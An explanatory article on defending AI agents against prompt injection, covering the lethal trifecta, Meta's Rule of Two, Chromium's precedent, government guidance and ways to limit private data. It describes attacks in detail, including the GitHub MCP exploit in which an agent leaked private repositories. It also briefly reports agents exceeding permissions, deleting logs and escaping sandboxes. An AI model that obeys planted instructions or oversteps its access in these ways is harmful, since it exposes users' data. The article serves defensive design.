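# Limiting what AI models can read: private data, untrusted content and the security of AI agents

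## Why what an AI model reads is a security question

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools that let it fetch data and take actions. People use agents to sort mail, search company documents, write software and book travel. Nearly all of this work requires the agent to read material its user did not write, some of it private and some of it from strangers. A language model cannot reliably distinguish instructions from information, so a stranger whose text reaches an agent may be able to steer it and then try to obtain any data the agent can access. One group of defences limits what the agent reads. Developers can give it less private data, let less outside text reach it, or keep the two apart.

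A user might ask an assistant with access to a mailbox of 20,000 messages what time tomorrow's flight leaves. The language model inside the assistant can only take in text and produce more, so it cannot open the mailbox itself. The context window is all the text the model has before it at one time. At the start of a session (a run of the agent that begins with a fresh context window), the window holds the developer's instructions, a description of the available tools and the user's question. The model writes a request to search the mail for a flight. Ordinary software around the model runs the search and adds the matching messages to the context window. The model reads them along with everything else in the window, may request one message in full, and replies with a time.

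Forkast's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* recounts that developers used to write custom code for each such link between a model and a store of data. On 25 November 2024, Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, introduced a common standard called the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Anthropic's *What is Model Context Protocol?* likens it to USB-C and presents it as a replacement for copying text by hand out of Google Drive, Slack or a code editor. In the version described in Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026), a host (the application the user interacts with) runs one or more clients, which connect it to servers. A server may provide access to a mailbox, a file store or a website, and it can offer the model both data to read and functions to run.

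A single request can involve several servers. WorkOS's *Everything your team needs to know about MCP in 2026* describes a user who wants a summary of a Slack discussion and a ticket for its main action item. The host contacts one server for Slack and another for Linear, a project-tracking service, and combines the results. The protocol's designers aim for "clear security boundaries", but those boundaries are between programs, so text from the mail server and text from a web server still end up in the same context window.

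### Instructions and data in one sequence

Before a model processes its context window, software cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The model then predicts the next token, adds it to the sequence and repeats. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, which David C wrote for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, concludes that a language model makes no distinction between data and instructions because it only ever predicts the next token.

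Alpay and Alpay (2026), in *AgentSecBench*, put the same point as a formula. Let *I* be the trusted instructions, from the developer and the user, and *O* the untrusted observations, such as retrieved documents, web text and the output of tools. The model receives

*z* = concat(*I*, *O*),

the two strung together, and computes each new token from the whole of *z*. It does so through attention, an operation that gives each token in the sequence a weight and mixes in the tokens' contents accordingly. A developer can put markers around *O*, or add a sentence warning the model not to obey it. These additions are more tokens in the sequence. They may shift the weights, but they do not force the influence of the untrusted text to zero, and an assistant on which the mail had zero influence could not report a flight time.

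Databases once had a similar problem, but programmers found a way to fix it. A website looks up a customer by sending its database a command in a language called SQL. If the site's code builds that command by pasting in whatever the visitor typed, a visitor can type a fragment of SQL instead of a name, and the database will run it. The fix is a parameterised query, in which the programmer writes the command with a blank in it and passes the visitor's text separately. The database then treats the text only as a value to look up, whatever characters it contains.

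In *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, the programmer Simon Willison (2022) wished for the same arrangement in language models, with one input for instructions and another for data. He noted in an update that OpenAI already had a model with two such inputs, and that attacks through the data input still worked. By April 2023 he thought a true equivalent would be "extremely difficult, if not impossible" to build on the existing architecture.

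Model developers have since tried to create the missing boundary through training. They mark each part of the context window with a role tag (system, user, tool and so on) and train the model to rank the roles, so that it should use an email or a web page as information without following instructions in it. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, tested whether the model keeps the tagged roles distinct internally. They wrapped identical copies of neutral web text in each of five role tags and trained a probe, a simple classifier, to predict the tag from the model's internal activations. Because the copies differed only in their tags, the probe could not learn from any other difference.

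Then they gave the probe text whose style and tag disagreed. In three of the models, text written in the style of a user but tagged as tool output still registered as user text with a probability of roughly 79% to 88%. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent send out private data, the attack success rate (the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's goal) rose from 2% where the probe found the least confusion between roles to 70% where it found the most. A probe needs access to a model's internals, which the makers of the leading commercial models do not give to outsiders, so some of those models may keep roles apart better.

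Alpay and Alpay draw a line between describing a boundary in a prompt and enforcing one. With a warning or a marker, the developer relies on the model to respect the boundary, and this may well reduce the number of successful attacks. A filter that removes the forbidden material before the model sees it does not depend on the model's behaviour in that way. Let *q* be the probability that forbidden material, whether a hostile instruction or a secret the user has no right to see, remains visible to the model. The overall risk of a violation is then

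*R* = *q* · *p*(open) + (1 − *q*) · *p*(closed),

where *p*(open) is the chance of a violation when the material is visible and *p*(closed) the chance when it is not. Better training and sterner warnings lower *p*(open). Restricting what the model reads lowers *q*, and *p*(closed) should be tiny, since the model would have to invent the secret or the forbidden command unprompted. The formula covers only material that someone has managed to identify as forbidden, which in a mailbox is much of the difficulty.

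### Prompt injection

An attack that exploits this weakness is called a prompt injection. Instructions hidden in content the model reads make it act against the wishes of its user or developer. Willison proposed the name on 12 September 2022, by analogy with SQL injection. The day before, Riley Goodside had shown that GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, would abandon a translation task when the text to be translated contained a conflicting instruction. Willison has since credited an online user called @himbodhisattva, who had used the term on 13 May 2022. That same month, according to Wikipedia, Jonathan Cefalu of the company Preamble reported the flaw to OpenAI under the name "command injection".

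In Goodside's demonstrations, the attacker was the person typing. This is called direct injection, and early on it mostly embarrassed whoever ran the service. For example, a recruitment startup released a Twitter bot that replied to any mention of remote work, and users soon got it to make absurd threats.

*Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) was the first systematic study of the more serious variety, indirect injection. In this kind of attack, the attacker never interacts directly with the AI system, but writes something that the system will later read on somebody else's behalf. Greshake and colleagues demonstrated this on Bing Chat, Microsoft's assistant, which could read whatever page the user had open in the browser. Text on the page affected the model even when it was invisible to the user. David C gives the example of a recruiter's tool that scores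 CVs, where an applicant hides an instruction to approve him in his own CV and the tool follows it.

Greshake and colleagues also classified how such text arrives. An attacker can publish it and wait for a search to retrieve it, or send it directly, for instance by email to someone whose assistant processes their mail. They foresaw assistants that would read an attacker's message, open personal data and email it out with no human involved, and email programs that would spread the injection from user to user as a computer worm. Much of this was a forecast in 2023, but by June 2025 Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, could name 17 products in which the attack had worked, including Microsoft 365 Copilot, Slack and ChatGPT. "Lethal trifecta" is his term for an agent's combination of private data, untrusted content and a channel through which data can leave.

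In jailbreaking, a user tries to get a model past its own safety rules, for example to extract a recipe for napalm, and no third party's text need be involved. Willison (2024) separates this from prompt injection because he worries that developers who confuse the two will dismiss injection as an embarrassment for the model vendor when their own users' data is at stake. Usage remains unsettled. Pillar Security, an AI security vendor, points out that two standard catalogues of AI attacks, OWASP's 2025 list and MITRE ATLAS, both classify jailbreaking as prompt injection. The narrower sense of prompt injection, which excludes jailbreaking, is more useful for discussing what models read. A developer can prevent indirect injection by keeping strangers' text out of the context window, but this does not stop users from jailbreaking the model themselves.

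### A deputy with two masters

Computer security had a name for this kind of failure, the confused deputy, long before language models. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes a compiler, a program that translates other programs into machine code, at a company that sold time on shared computers. The compiler had permission to write files in its own system directory because it kept usage statistics there. It also let each user name a file to receive debugging output. One user gave it the name of the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the company lost its billing information. The code that wrote the debugging output had been correct when it was written. Hardy argues that the problem arose because the compiler "serves two masters", carried some authority from each, and had no way to specify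 which authority to use for a given file.

Hardy's remedy was to tie each permission to a particular file, so that a user's request could carry only the rights the user had passed along with it. A mail assistant is also a confused deputy, but it is harder to fix because it holds its user's authority over the mailbox and reads strangers' words in the same context window. David C calls language models "inherently confusable" for this reason, and warns designers to consider the worst an attacker could do with direct use of the agent's tools. The same article cites a rule of thumb from an exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to those of that party. An assistant reading a stranger's message should therefore not be able to search the mailbox, since the stranger would not be allowed to search it.

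By that standard, the assistant with the flight question has far too much access. It needs only one message, the airline's confirmation, but it can read all 20,000. In an ordinary mailbox, the others will include password resets, letters from the bank, and things that friends and colleagues wrote in confidence. Anyone who knows the address can also add a message by sending an email, without breaking in or having any special skill. If the new message mentions a flight, the search may well return it alongside the real confirmation, and the model will read both as results of the same search.

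Security engineers describe the two halves of this exposure as the attack surface and the blast radius. The attack surface is the set of points at which an attacker can influence a system. For the mail assistant, it includes everyone who can send its user an email, and it grows if the assistant also opens web pages or shared files. The blast radius is the most damage a successful attack can do. For the mail assistant, that is the loss of everything in the mailbox, plus whatever the assistant can do with its other tools, such as sending or deleting mail. Willison, in *Prompt injection*, a running series of posts, recommends that developers "limit the blast radius", which is sensible advice for anyone who cannot rule out an attack.

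The older idea behind that advice is least privilege. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder stated that every program and every user should "operate using the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". University courses still teach from their text, and Levchenko's slides for *Principles* (2017) include the page. Saltzer and Schroeder proposed the rule mainly to limit the damage from an accident or error, but they added that it also leaves fewer programs to audit when someone suspects misuse of a privilege.

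The rule is easiest to apply to a program with a fixed job. An assistant's job changes with each request, so "the least set" is hard to write down in advance. For example, nobody knows which of the 20,000 messages holds the flight time until something has searched them. Whoever sets the limits has to ask what an attacker could steal or damage through the agent, and who can get text to the model.

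## Rules about which capabilities an agent may combine

The mail assistant from the flight example can read private mail, and any stranger can write to it. To steal that mail, an attacker also needs the assistant to be able to send it out. In June 2025, Willison set out the lethal trifecta, a warning against combining these three capabilities in one agent. He addressed it to people who connect tools to a model but cannot fix the model itself.

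### The lethal trifecta

Willison starts from the weakness already described, that a model may follow any instruction in its context window, whoever wrote it. The same model can respond differently to the same text on two occasions, so he writes only of a "very good chance" that a planted instruction works. He argues that to steal data, an attacker needs private data within the agent's reach, a way to put text in front of the model, and an outbound channel, which is any route by which information can leave the system.

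Because theft needs all three, removing any one of them prevents it. Suppose the mail assistant has no outbound channel. A planted instruction may cause the model to search for password resets and copy them into its context window, but the model can't send them to the attacker. If the assistant instead has no private data, it can send the attacker only material that was never secret. Both protections hold even if the model follows the attacker's instructions, because the software around the model determines which data and tools it has. Removing untrusted content keeps those instructions from reaching the model at all. The model could still leak something by mistake, but not at an attacker's direction.

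Willison's argument shows what theft requires, but not how often it happens when all three parts are present. For that, he relies on his collection of incidents. How vendors responded also supports his reasoning: nearly all of them fixed their products promptly, usually by closing the route used for exfiltration (sending private data to an attacker through an outbound channel). The models presumably remained about as easy to deceive as before, but attackers could no longer use that route to get the data out.

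Anyone applying the test has to count capabilities rather than tools, because a single tool may supply several. GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, offers an official MCP server that had all three. It let an agent read private code and public issues, which are reports that an attacker can file. The agent could then publish what it found in a pull request, a proposed change to a project's code. An email tool is nearly as bad, because the same mailbox holds the private data and receives the attacker's messages.

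Outbound channels are the easiest part to overlook. Willison considers them almost limitless, because data can leave through any tool that can make a web request, an image that loads automatically or a link that the user clicks. A vendor can look for these channels in its own product, but not when a customer uses MCP to combine one company's mail server with another's web tool. Willison advises those customers to avoid the combination entirely.

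### Filters and repeated attempts

Many vendors sell filters, or "guardrails", that try to recognise and block attacks. Willison says vendors tend to claim that these catch about 95% of attacks, which he considers a failing grade in web security. His standard is reasonable because attackers can try as many times as they like.

Let *p* be the probability that a single attempt gets past the filter and succeeds. The attempt fails with probability 1 − *p*. If the attempts are independent, so that the result of one gives no information about the result of another, then all *n* of them fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The probability of at least one success is therefore

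1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

If *p* = 1%, an attacker has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts and a 99% chance in 500. If the filter lets 5% of attempts through, the chance exceeds 50% after 14 attempts. Making the filter ten times better means the attacker needs roughly ten times as many attempts for the same chance of success, but each extra email costs almost nothing. If a developer has removed the capability that the attack needs, *p* is zero, and so is the chance of success for every *n*.

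Real attempts are rarely independent, so the formula can understate or overstate the danger. It understates the danger when attackers learn from their failures. David C expects attackers will need to refine their attacks, and warns against filters that look for known bad phrases because an instruction can be reworded in endless ways. In *New prompt injection papers*, Willison (2025) describes tests in which researchers who could keep revising their attacks defeated most of 12 published defences over 90% of the time.

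The formula overstates the danger when the attempts resemble one another. A filter that blocks a message will probably block an exact copy, so sending a thousand copies may be little more likely to succeed than sending one. As an extreme case, suppose that 1% of assistants fall for a certain message every time and the other 99% never do. The average success rate is 1%, but sending the message 100 times to one randomly chosen assistant also has only a 1% chance of succeeding. Sending it once each to 100 randomly chosen assistants brings the chance of at least one success back to 63%, so the risk remains high for a company with many users.

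Defenders can also interrupt a series of attack attempts. David C recommends logging failed tool calls, since they may reveal an attacker who is still practising. OpenAI's security chief, Dane Stuckey, has described a rapid-response system for blocking attack campaigns as the company discovers them. Willison likes the idea but points out that it comes too late for the first users a new attack reaches.

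The zero for a removed capability is also an idealisation, because software enforces the removal and a bug could restore the capability. But an engineer can inspect and repair the code that withholds a tool, whereas nobody can list all the wordings that a filter will miss.

### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), which appeared on 31 October, turns this reasoning into a design rule. An agent may have no more than two of these properties within one session:

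- A: it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- B: it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change state or communicate externally.

Properties B and C are broader than their counterparts in the trifecta. A company's production settings count under B even if they contain no personal information. "Changing state" in C means altering something outside the model, such as by deleting a file or placing an order, so the rule also applies to sabotage. Meta intends the rule to last only until researchers find a reliable way to detect and refuse prompt injection.

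Some tasks need all three properties. Meta does not allow an agent that combines all three in one session to run autonomously. At a minimum, it requires supervision through human approval or "another reliable means of validation".

The session matters because a new one begins with a fresh context window. An agent that reads the web in one session and company files in the next does not carry the attacker's text into the second session unless it saved notes that the second session opens. Those notes would be untrusted content, so the new session would have property A once it read them.

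Meta also allows an agent to change configuration within a session, provided the change blocks the attacker's path. Its example is an agent that starts in AC, with access to the internet and no private data. When the agent has finished its research, the developer's software disables communication and gives the agent access to the company's internal systems, which puts it in AB. The context window may now hold both an attacker's instruction and company secrets. The model may obey the instruction, but it has no way to send the secrets anywhere.

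This switch has to be one-way, because if the software restored communication later in the session, the instruction and the secrets would still be in the context window and the attack could be completed. Meta's example mentions only disabling communication. Since C also includes changing state, the internal systems would have to be read-only as well, or the planted instruction could still cause damage there.

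Meta illustrates the choices with an imaginary assistant called Email-Bot, which summarises new mail, searches the inbox and sends replies. An attacker sends it a spam message with instructions to gather the inbox's private contents and forward them. If Email-Bot has all three properties, it can carry out the whole theft. The developer can prevent this with any of three configurations.

In BC, Email-Bot processes mail only from trustworthy senders, such as close friends. The spam never enters the context window, so the bot can still access the inbox and send email. This protection depends on nobody else gaining control of the friends' accounts. It also makes the assistant much less useful, because the bot can't process mail such as a flight confirmation from an airline.

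In AC, Email-Bot can read mail from anyone and send freely, but it has no access to sensitive data or systems. Meta suggests a test environment used for training, where a spam email could take full control of the model without any meaningful effect. This setup is reasonable for developing an email assistant but hardly suitable for offering one to users, since a real inbox contains private data.

In AB, Email-Bot reads all incoming email, including spam, and can search the private inbox. It may send new messages only to trusted recipients or after a human has checked the draft, so the theft fails at the last step, when the data would be sent out. AB is the natural choice for the flight question, because the user wants an answer on the screen and the assistant doesn't need to write to anybody. The drawback is that a user who wants it to answer strangers must read every draft.

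Meta applies the rule to three other hypothetical agents:

| Agent | Configuration | What it needs to do | What the developer restricts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public travel assistant | AB | Search the web for travel information and use the customer's private details to make bookings | C: a human confirms every action, such as a reservation or deposit, and the agent opens only web addresses returned by trusted sources |
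| Web research assistant | AC | Fill in forms, send many requests to arbitrary websites and read the results | B: the browser runs in a restrictive sandbox (an isolated environment) without preloaded session data, and the agent gets little private information beyond the user's request |
| Internal coding agent | BC | Write and run code across company infrastructure, including some production systems, with few human interruptions | A: software filters all data by who wrote it, and human reviewers can release material that it blocked by mistake |

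In each design the developer restricts the third property but does not fully remove it. The travel assistant can still spend money once the customer agrees. It can also make web requests, and an attacker could have it build a web address containing the customer's passport number, so Meta forbids addresses that the agent has composed itself. The coding agent still reads documents, and its safety depends on the records of who wrote them. Meeting the rule therefore protects only as well as the control on the restricted property does. If a customer confirmed an action carelessly or an author record was false, the agent would have all three properties again.

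The "logged out mode" in ChatGPT Atlas, OpenAI's browser with a built-in agent, is close to the AC design. It lets the agent act on websites without the user's credentials. Willison calls this very smart. He is more worried about the logged-in mode, because ordinary users must judge which sites are safe enough for an agent that holds their credentials.

### The precedent in Chromium

Meta took the name and form of its rule from Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome browser. Chromium's *The Rule Of 2* tells programmers to combine no more than two of three things: untrustworthy inputs, an unsafe implementation language and high privilege. Willison (2025), in *Chromium Docs*, dates the guideline to 2019 and credits Alex Russell with pointing out, some months before Meta published its rule, that the guideline resembles the trifecta.

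An unsafe language in this sense is one like C or C++, where a programming error can let a malicious file corrupt the program's memory and perhaps take control of the program. As of March 2019, all but about 5 of the 130 public Chromium bugs rated critical obviously came from memory corruption. A browser constantly has to open files from strangers, so Chromium's engineers assume that mistakes will occur and try to prevent any single one from causing a disaster.

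Chrome's security team generally refuses to approve new code that handles untrusted input, is written in a memory-unsafe language and runs with high privileges. The programmer can rewrite the code in a memory-safe language such as Rust, run it in a sandbox with few privileges, or prove cryptographically that the input comes from a trusted company. If an image must come from a stranger, a program with few privileges can convert it into plain pixels, and the privileged program then reads only the pixels.

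Agent developers lack one option that Chromium programmers have, which is to avoid the unsafe language. A Chromium programmer can replace C++ with Rust, but no available model reliably ignores planted instructions, so every agent is in effect written in the unsafe language. Meta's rule keeps untrustworthy inputs as a category and divides high privilege into what an agent can access (B) and what it can do (C). A model that could reliably refuse injections would be the equivalent of Rust, and Meta's rule is meant to apply only until such a model exists.

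Chromium's document acknowledges existing violations of its own rule, including a networking process on Windows that is written in C++, handles untrustworthy data and does not run in a sandbox by default. The team's priority is to prevent new violations, which it can do because it reviews every change to one browser, while the makers of agents have no common reviewer. Meta suggests that tools could declare their Rule of Two properties, so that software could allow an action, block it or request approval according to the developer's policy.

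### Objections and limits

Willison welcomed Meta's rule because his own, the trifecta, covers only data theft, and an attacker who controls an agent can do worse things. He later objected to Meta's diagram, which labelled every pair of properties "safe", including untrustworthy inputs with the power to change state (AC). He argued that this pair can cause harm even without private data, and that an exception for it would make the rule less simple.

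Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that B covers any sensitive system, whether or not it holds private data. An agent without B may write and communicate freely only where nothing important to its user's security is at stake, such as inside a tight sandbox. Meta also changed the label in its diagram from "safe" to "lower risk". One of the rule's authors described it as a minimum bar for preventing the most serious consequences of prompt injection and did not claim that meeting it makes an agent secure enough.

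This answers the objection for an agent in a sandbox, but the answer depends heavily on what counts as "sensitive". For example, an agent with no private data might read public web pages and post comments on a forum. An attacker could use it to spread spam or lies about a third person. Ayzenberg's definition concerns harm to the agent's own user, so a developer could place this agent in AC and satisfy the rule.

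Meta concedes much of this in its own list of limits. The rule does not protect against the spread of spam, agents' mistakes, excessive privileges or less serious results of prompt injection, such as false information in an answer. An attacker could therefore trick Email-Bot in AB into giving its user the wrong flight time. Designs that meet the rule can also fail when a user confirms a warning without reading it.

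For these reasons Meta presents the rule as a supplement to least privilege. The mail assistant could satisfy the Rule of Two in the AB configuration and still have access to far more of the mailbox than it needs. Meta also admits that some of the most sought-after agents do not fit the rule well. An agent that works in the background may need all three properties when nobody is available to approve its actions. The company is researching whether other AI systems could supervise such agents, though that would again make security depend on a model's judgement.

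### Government guidance

Government agencies also treat prompt injection as a risk that will remain. David C told developers in December 2025 that no product would remove it, and that they should reduce both the likelihood and the impact of an attack. He puts more weight on deterministic safeguards, meaning ordinary software that constrains what the system can do, than on keeping malicious content away from the model. He suggests that a task may be a poor use for a language model if the organisation cannot tolerate the remaining risk. He fears a repeat of SQL injection, which programmers brought under control only after a decade of breaches.

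Six agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US went further in joint guidance, which the US cybersecurity agency CISA (2026) announced on 1 May. The guidance, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Cyber Security Centre, 2026), advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems. The agencies say that filtering and checking an agent's inputs can "partially mitigate" many common risks.

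The agencies illustrate the danger with a procurement agent. An organisation gives it wide access to financial systems, email and contracts to save effort, and reviews the permissions only at the start. An attacker then compromises a minor tool that the agent uses. The attacker can now alter contracts and approve payments through the agent, and the logs look normal because a trusted agent performed every action. The minor tool alone could have done little damage, so most of the loss comes from the permissions the organisation gave the agent.

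Another of their scenarios shows how hard it can be to classify an input. A company gives an agent broad write access so that it can install security patches. An employee outside the privileged IT group asks it to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs, and the agent deletes the logs. No data leaves the company, so the trifecta does not apply. The Rule of Two applies only if the designer counted a colleague's request as an untrustworthy input.

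The agencies want designers or operators, never the agent itself, to decide which actions need human approval. They would require approval wherever a mistake could do serious damage, including when an agent sends data out of the network or deletes critical records. This is stricter than Meta's rule in one important case. Meta's internal coding agent may change production systems with little human involvement as long as its inputs are trustworthy, whereas the agencies would have a person approve any high-impact action, whatever the agent has been reading. Their scenarios are hypothetical and they report no tests, so the guidance rests on expert judgement. They ask organisations to put containment and reversibility ahead of efficiency until security practices mature.

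The UK's National Cyber Security Centre, which employs David C and co-wrote the joint guidance, later issued more specific advice. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*, the centre published these interim recommendations on 20 August 2026, after several incidents in which AI models took unauthorised actions. It tells organisations not to rely solely on a model's built-in safeguards. For higher-risk agents, it recommends a sandbox that blocks network connections by default where possible and allows only those the task requires.

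The centre also wants organisations to count credentials such as API keys and logged-in sessions as part of an agent's blast radius. An agent that holds a key can do whatever the key permits, even if its designer intended a much narrower task. The centre also warns that agents may find weaknesses in the controls around them and escape a sandbox, so a capable agent may still be able to use a capability that its developer tried to remove.

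## Giving the model less private data

A developer can give an agent almost any amount of private data, from a whole mailbox down to one line of one email, although the Rule of Two treats access to such data as something an agent either has or lacks. The principle of data minimisation holds that a system should receive only the personal data its purpose requires. This protects people from careless handling of their data and, in an agent, also limits the damage an attack can do.

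The private data at risk includes whatever the agent could still fetch, as well as what is already in the context window. OpenAI's guide for companies, *Agent security in the enterprise* (August 2026), uses the term "reachable surface" for the data and systems an agent can access, the actions it can take and the destinations it can contact. A mail assistant may show the model a single message from a mailbox of 20,000 and still be able to search the rest.

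For the question about tomorrow's flight, the main methods would work like this, starting with the coarsest:

| Method | What enters the context window | Who enforces the limit | What an attacker could still reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| No login | The user's question and public web pages | The browser, which withholds the user's logins | Whatever the user types in, such as a flight number |
| Separate account | Messages from an address used only for travel | The mail provider | All travel mail, including bookings and passport details |
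| Limited permission | Messages from one folder or the past month | The mail provider, or software in front of it | Everything in that folder or month |
| Single-record retrieval | One airline confirmation | The software that runs the search | One message if the search is fixed, or the whole mailbox if the model can word its own searches |
| Removed or replaced fields | The flight number and departure time | A filter between the mailbox and the model | The remaining fields and anything they imply |
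| Credential proxy | Search results, but no password or token | The proxy | Any message the proxy will fetch |

Developers can combine these methods. For example, a proxy can hold a token that covers only one folder, and a filter can strip private data from the messages the proxy returns.

### No login, a second account or invented data

The coarsest of these limits is the logged-out mode of Atlas, the browser that OpenAI launched in October 2025. Websites recognise a signed-in visitor by cookies, small files that the browser stores and sends back with each request. According to OpenAI's *Using Ask ChatGPT sidebar and ChatGPT Agent on Atlas*, in logged-out mode the agent used no existing cookies and could sign in to an account only with the user's specific approval. In logged-in mode, it could use any site where the user was already signed in.

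OpenAI's *Hardening Atlas against prompt injection* acknowledges that an agent is a more valuable target when it works with its user's own context and data. Axios' *What to know about Atlas, OpenAI's new web browser* (2025) quoted a warning displayed in Atlas that attackers might break its safeguards to reach the user's data or act as the user on logged-in sites.

A logged-out agent cannot open the mailbox. The user would have to find the flight number and type it in, and the agent could then look up the departure time on a public page. An attacker who controlled that page could steal the flight number but nothing else from the mailbox. However, the user would have done the hardest part of the job. If the user instead approves an ordinary login to the mail site, the agent will usually get access to the whole account, including all 20,000 messages.

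Engadget's *OpenAI's browser isn't dead, it just moved to the ChatGPT app* (2026) reported in July that OpenAI would retire Atlas on 9 August and move its functions to the ChatGPT desktop app and a Chrome extension. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI to shut down ChatGPT Atlas browser*, the app's browser can log in to accounts, and OpenAI has added another browser that agents can use on OpenAI's servers. This remote browser does not automatically share the cookies on the user's computer, so it could offer similar protection until the user signs in there.

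With a separate account, the assistant can still read real mail. The user could open a second address for travel, have airlines write to it, and connect only that address to the assistant. A successful attack would then expose every booking, but not bank letters or private correspondence. The user has to give airlines the new address consistently, because the assistant can't find a booking sent to the old one.

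Developers can test an agent on invented data. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Atlas for Enterprise* advised companies to try the browser with non-sensitive test data and without credentials for live systems. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* recommends using fake data first with remote tools that are not in Anthropic's reviewed directory. With an invented mailbox, a developer can plant an attack and observe the result without risking anyone's mail. However, the operator of a remote tool can change it after approval, so a tool that behaves well in a test may still behave badly later.

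### Permissions for one folder, repository or period

A service can also restrict what a login covers. It issues a token, a string of characters that the agent's software presents with each request, and rejects any request outside the token's scope. For example, a token might let the mail assistant read the travel folder but not open other folders or send anything. The mail provider's computers check each request, so the limit holds even if an attacker controls the model.

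Choosing a scope that fits the task is hard. A token that lets the agent read only the past 30 days of email would exclude the confirmation of a flight booked six months ago but include this morning's password reset. A token limited to the travel folder works only if the mail is in the right folders. A rule that sorts emails containing the word "flight" into that folder would also put an attacker's message there if it used the word.

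Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent for office work, limits access by folder. The user selects a folder, and the agent's code runs in a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system. The virtual machine can access only the selected folder and a settings folder on the real computer. Users can also make the selected folder read-only, or let the agent edit files but not delete them. Anthropic warns that a link inside the folder may point to a file outside it, so the software must check where a link leads before deciding whether to allow access.

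The GitHub server discussed under the lethal trifecta had no such limit. *GitHub MCP Exploited* (26 May 2025), by the security company Invariant Labs, demonstrates the attack on an account set up for the purpose. The account had a public repository (a store for a project's code) containing a Pac-Man game, and several private repositories containing personal projects. The researchers put instructions for an agent in an issue they filed on the public repository.

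Acting as the account's owner, they then asked Claude Desktop to look at the game's open issues. Claude Desktop was running Claude 4 Opus and was connected to GitHub's official MCP server. The agent read the planted issue, opened the private repositories, and published what it found in a pull request on the game's public repository. Anyone could then read the names of private projects, the owner's salary and their plan to move to South America.

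The request concerned one public repository, but the agent's permission covered the whole account. *Attack via GitHub MCP server*, from heise online, explains that the server gave the agent access to private information because it worked on the user's account. Invariant Labs stress that the server's code had no flaw that GitHub could patch. Claude Desktop asked the user to confirm each tool call by default, but the researchers note that many users choose to allow all calls and stop watching. The researchers gave no success rate and stole nothing from a real user, so their demonstration shows that the attack is possible but not how often it works.

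A token that covered only the game's repository would have prevented the leak. Invariant Labs also propose limiting an agent to one repository per session, a rule that software outside the model can enforce. The software blocks any call whose repository owner or name differs from that in earlier calls. Once the agent has read the game's issues, it cannot open a private repository until a new session begins. This would inconvenience programmers who want to copy a fix between two projects. Invariant Labs sell software that enforces such rules, so they have an interest in recommending them, though the logic is easy to check.

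### The same limit for every tool

The one-repository rule applies only to the calls it inspects. If the agent can also run commands on the user's computer, it may be able to read a copy of the private repository from the disk. Similarly, a developer may bar the mail tool from the folder of bank letters, but a file tool might open a backup of that folder on the laptop. A calendar tool might show appointments that the mail program created from private messages. To keep a file from the model, the developer has to block every tool that can read the file or a copy of it.

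Claude Cowork's folder limit holds only until the user adds connectors to other services. Anthropic also moved local MCP servers out of the virtual machine, because some need to interact with programs on the user's computer and the virtual machine made them harder to audit. Servers outside it aren't subject to the folder limit, so administrators have to decide which ones to allow.

Programs can also combine their permissions. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack on Android phones in which one app can read Gmail credentials and another can use the internet. The first app passes the credentials to the second, which sends them out. Neither app could do this alone. Agents that exchange messages can combine their access in the same way.

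OpenAI advises companies to check authorisation in the system that holds the data, so that the check applies whichever tool made the request. It also recommends testing tools in combination and reviewing them again after updates, because an update may let a read-only connector write data.

The model may not obey a limit written into the prompt, like any other warning, even if the limit is meant to cover every tool. One of the experiments below found that agents sometimes open records they were told in the prompt to avoid, even without an attacker's instructions.

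### One record, or part of one

The mail assistant needs only one message, so a developer could build a tool that returns only one. It might search for the newest message from a known airline containing tomorrow's date and add it to the context window. The model could use the tool but not change the search. An attacker who controlled the model then couldn't use that tool to steal anything else from the mailbox.

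If the model can choose the search terms, retrieving one record at a time protects much less. An injected instruction could make it search for the flight, then password resets, then the bank. Each search returns a single message, but the whole mailbox remains reachable. A fixed search avoids this, but it works only for questions the developer anticipated.

Software can also remove parts of a record before passing it to the model. An airline's confirmation might contain a passport number, a home address and the last digits of a payment card, none of which the model needs to report a departure time. This works well when the data has labelled fields. In a letter from a friend, which has none, the filter would have to interpret the text to find the private parts.

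Some tasks require a value that the model has no reason to read. When a model fills in an airline check-in form, for instance, the software can give it a placeholder instead of the passport number. The model puts the placeholder in the right box, and the software restores the real number before submitting the form. The software must restore the number only in data sent to the airline. If it did so in every outgoing message, an attacker could have the model email them the placeholder and receive the real passport number.

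### Credentials the model never sees

Passwords, keys and tokens should be handled separately from other private data because they give access to further data and may still work after the session ends. A credential proxy, also called a broker, keeps them out of the context window. For example, the model writes a request to search the mail, and the proxy adds the token, sends the request to the mail provider and returns the results. Because the token is never in the model's context, an attacker who controls the model can't make it reveal the token.

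In Claude Cowork, the user's credentials stay in the computer's keychain, its protected store for passwords. The virtual machine receives a session token with reduced rights, which Anthropic can revoke without revoking the user's credentials. OpenAI recommends a similar arrangement for companies, in which the system creates a token for each task a person gives an agent. The agent's software exchanges that token for short-lived credentials that each work for a particular resource and action.

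A proxy prevents an attacker from stealing the credential but not from misusing it. If the proxy will run any search, an attacker can still get the model to read the entire mailbox, so the proxy's token also needs a narrow scope. Hiding the mail password from the model also doesn't hide other credentials in the mailbox, such as password-reset links and one-time login codes.

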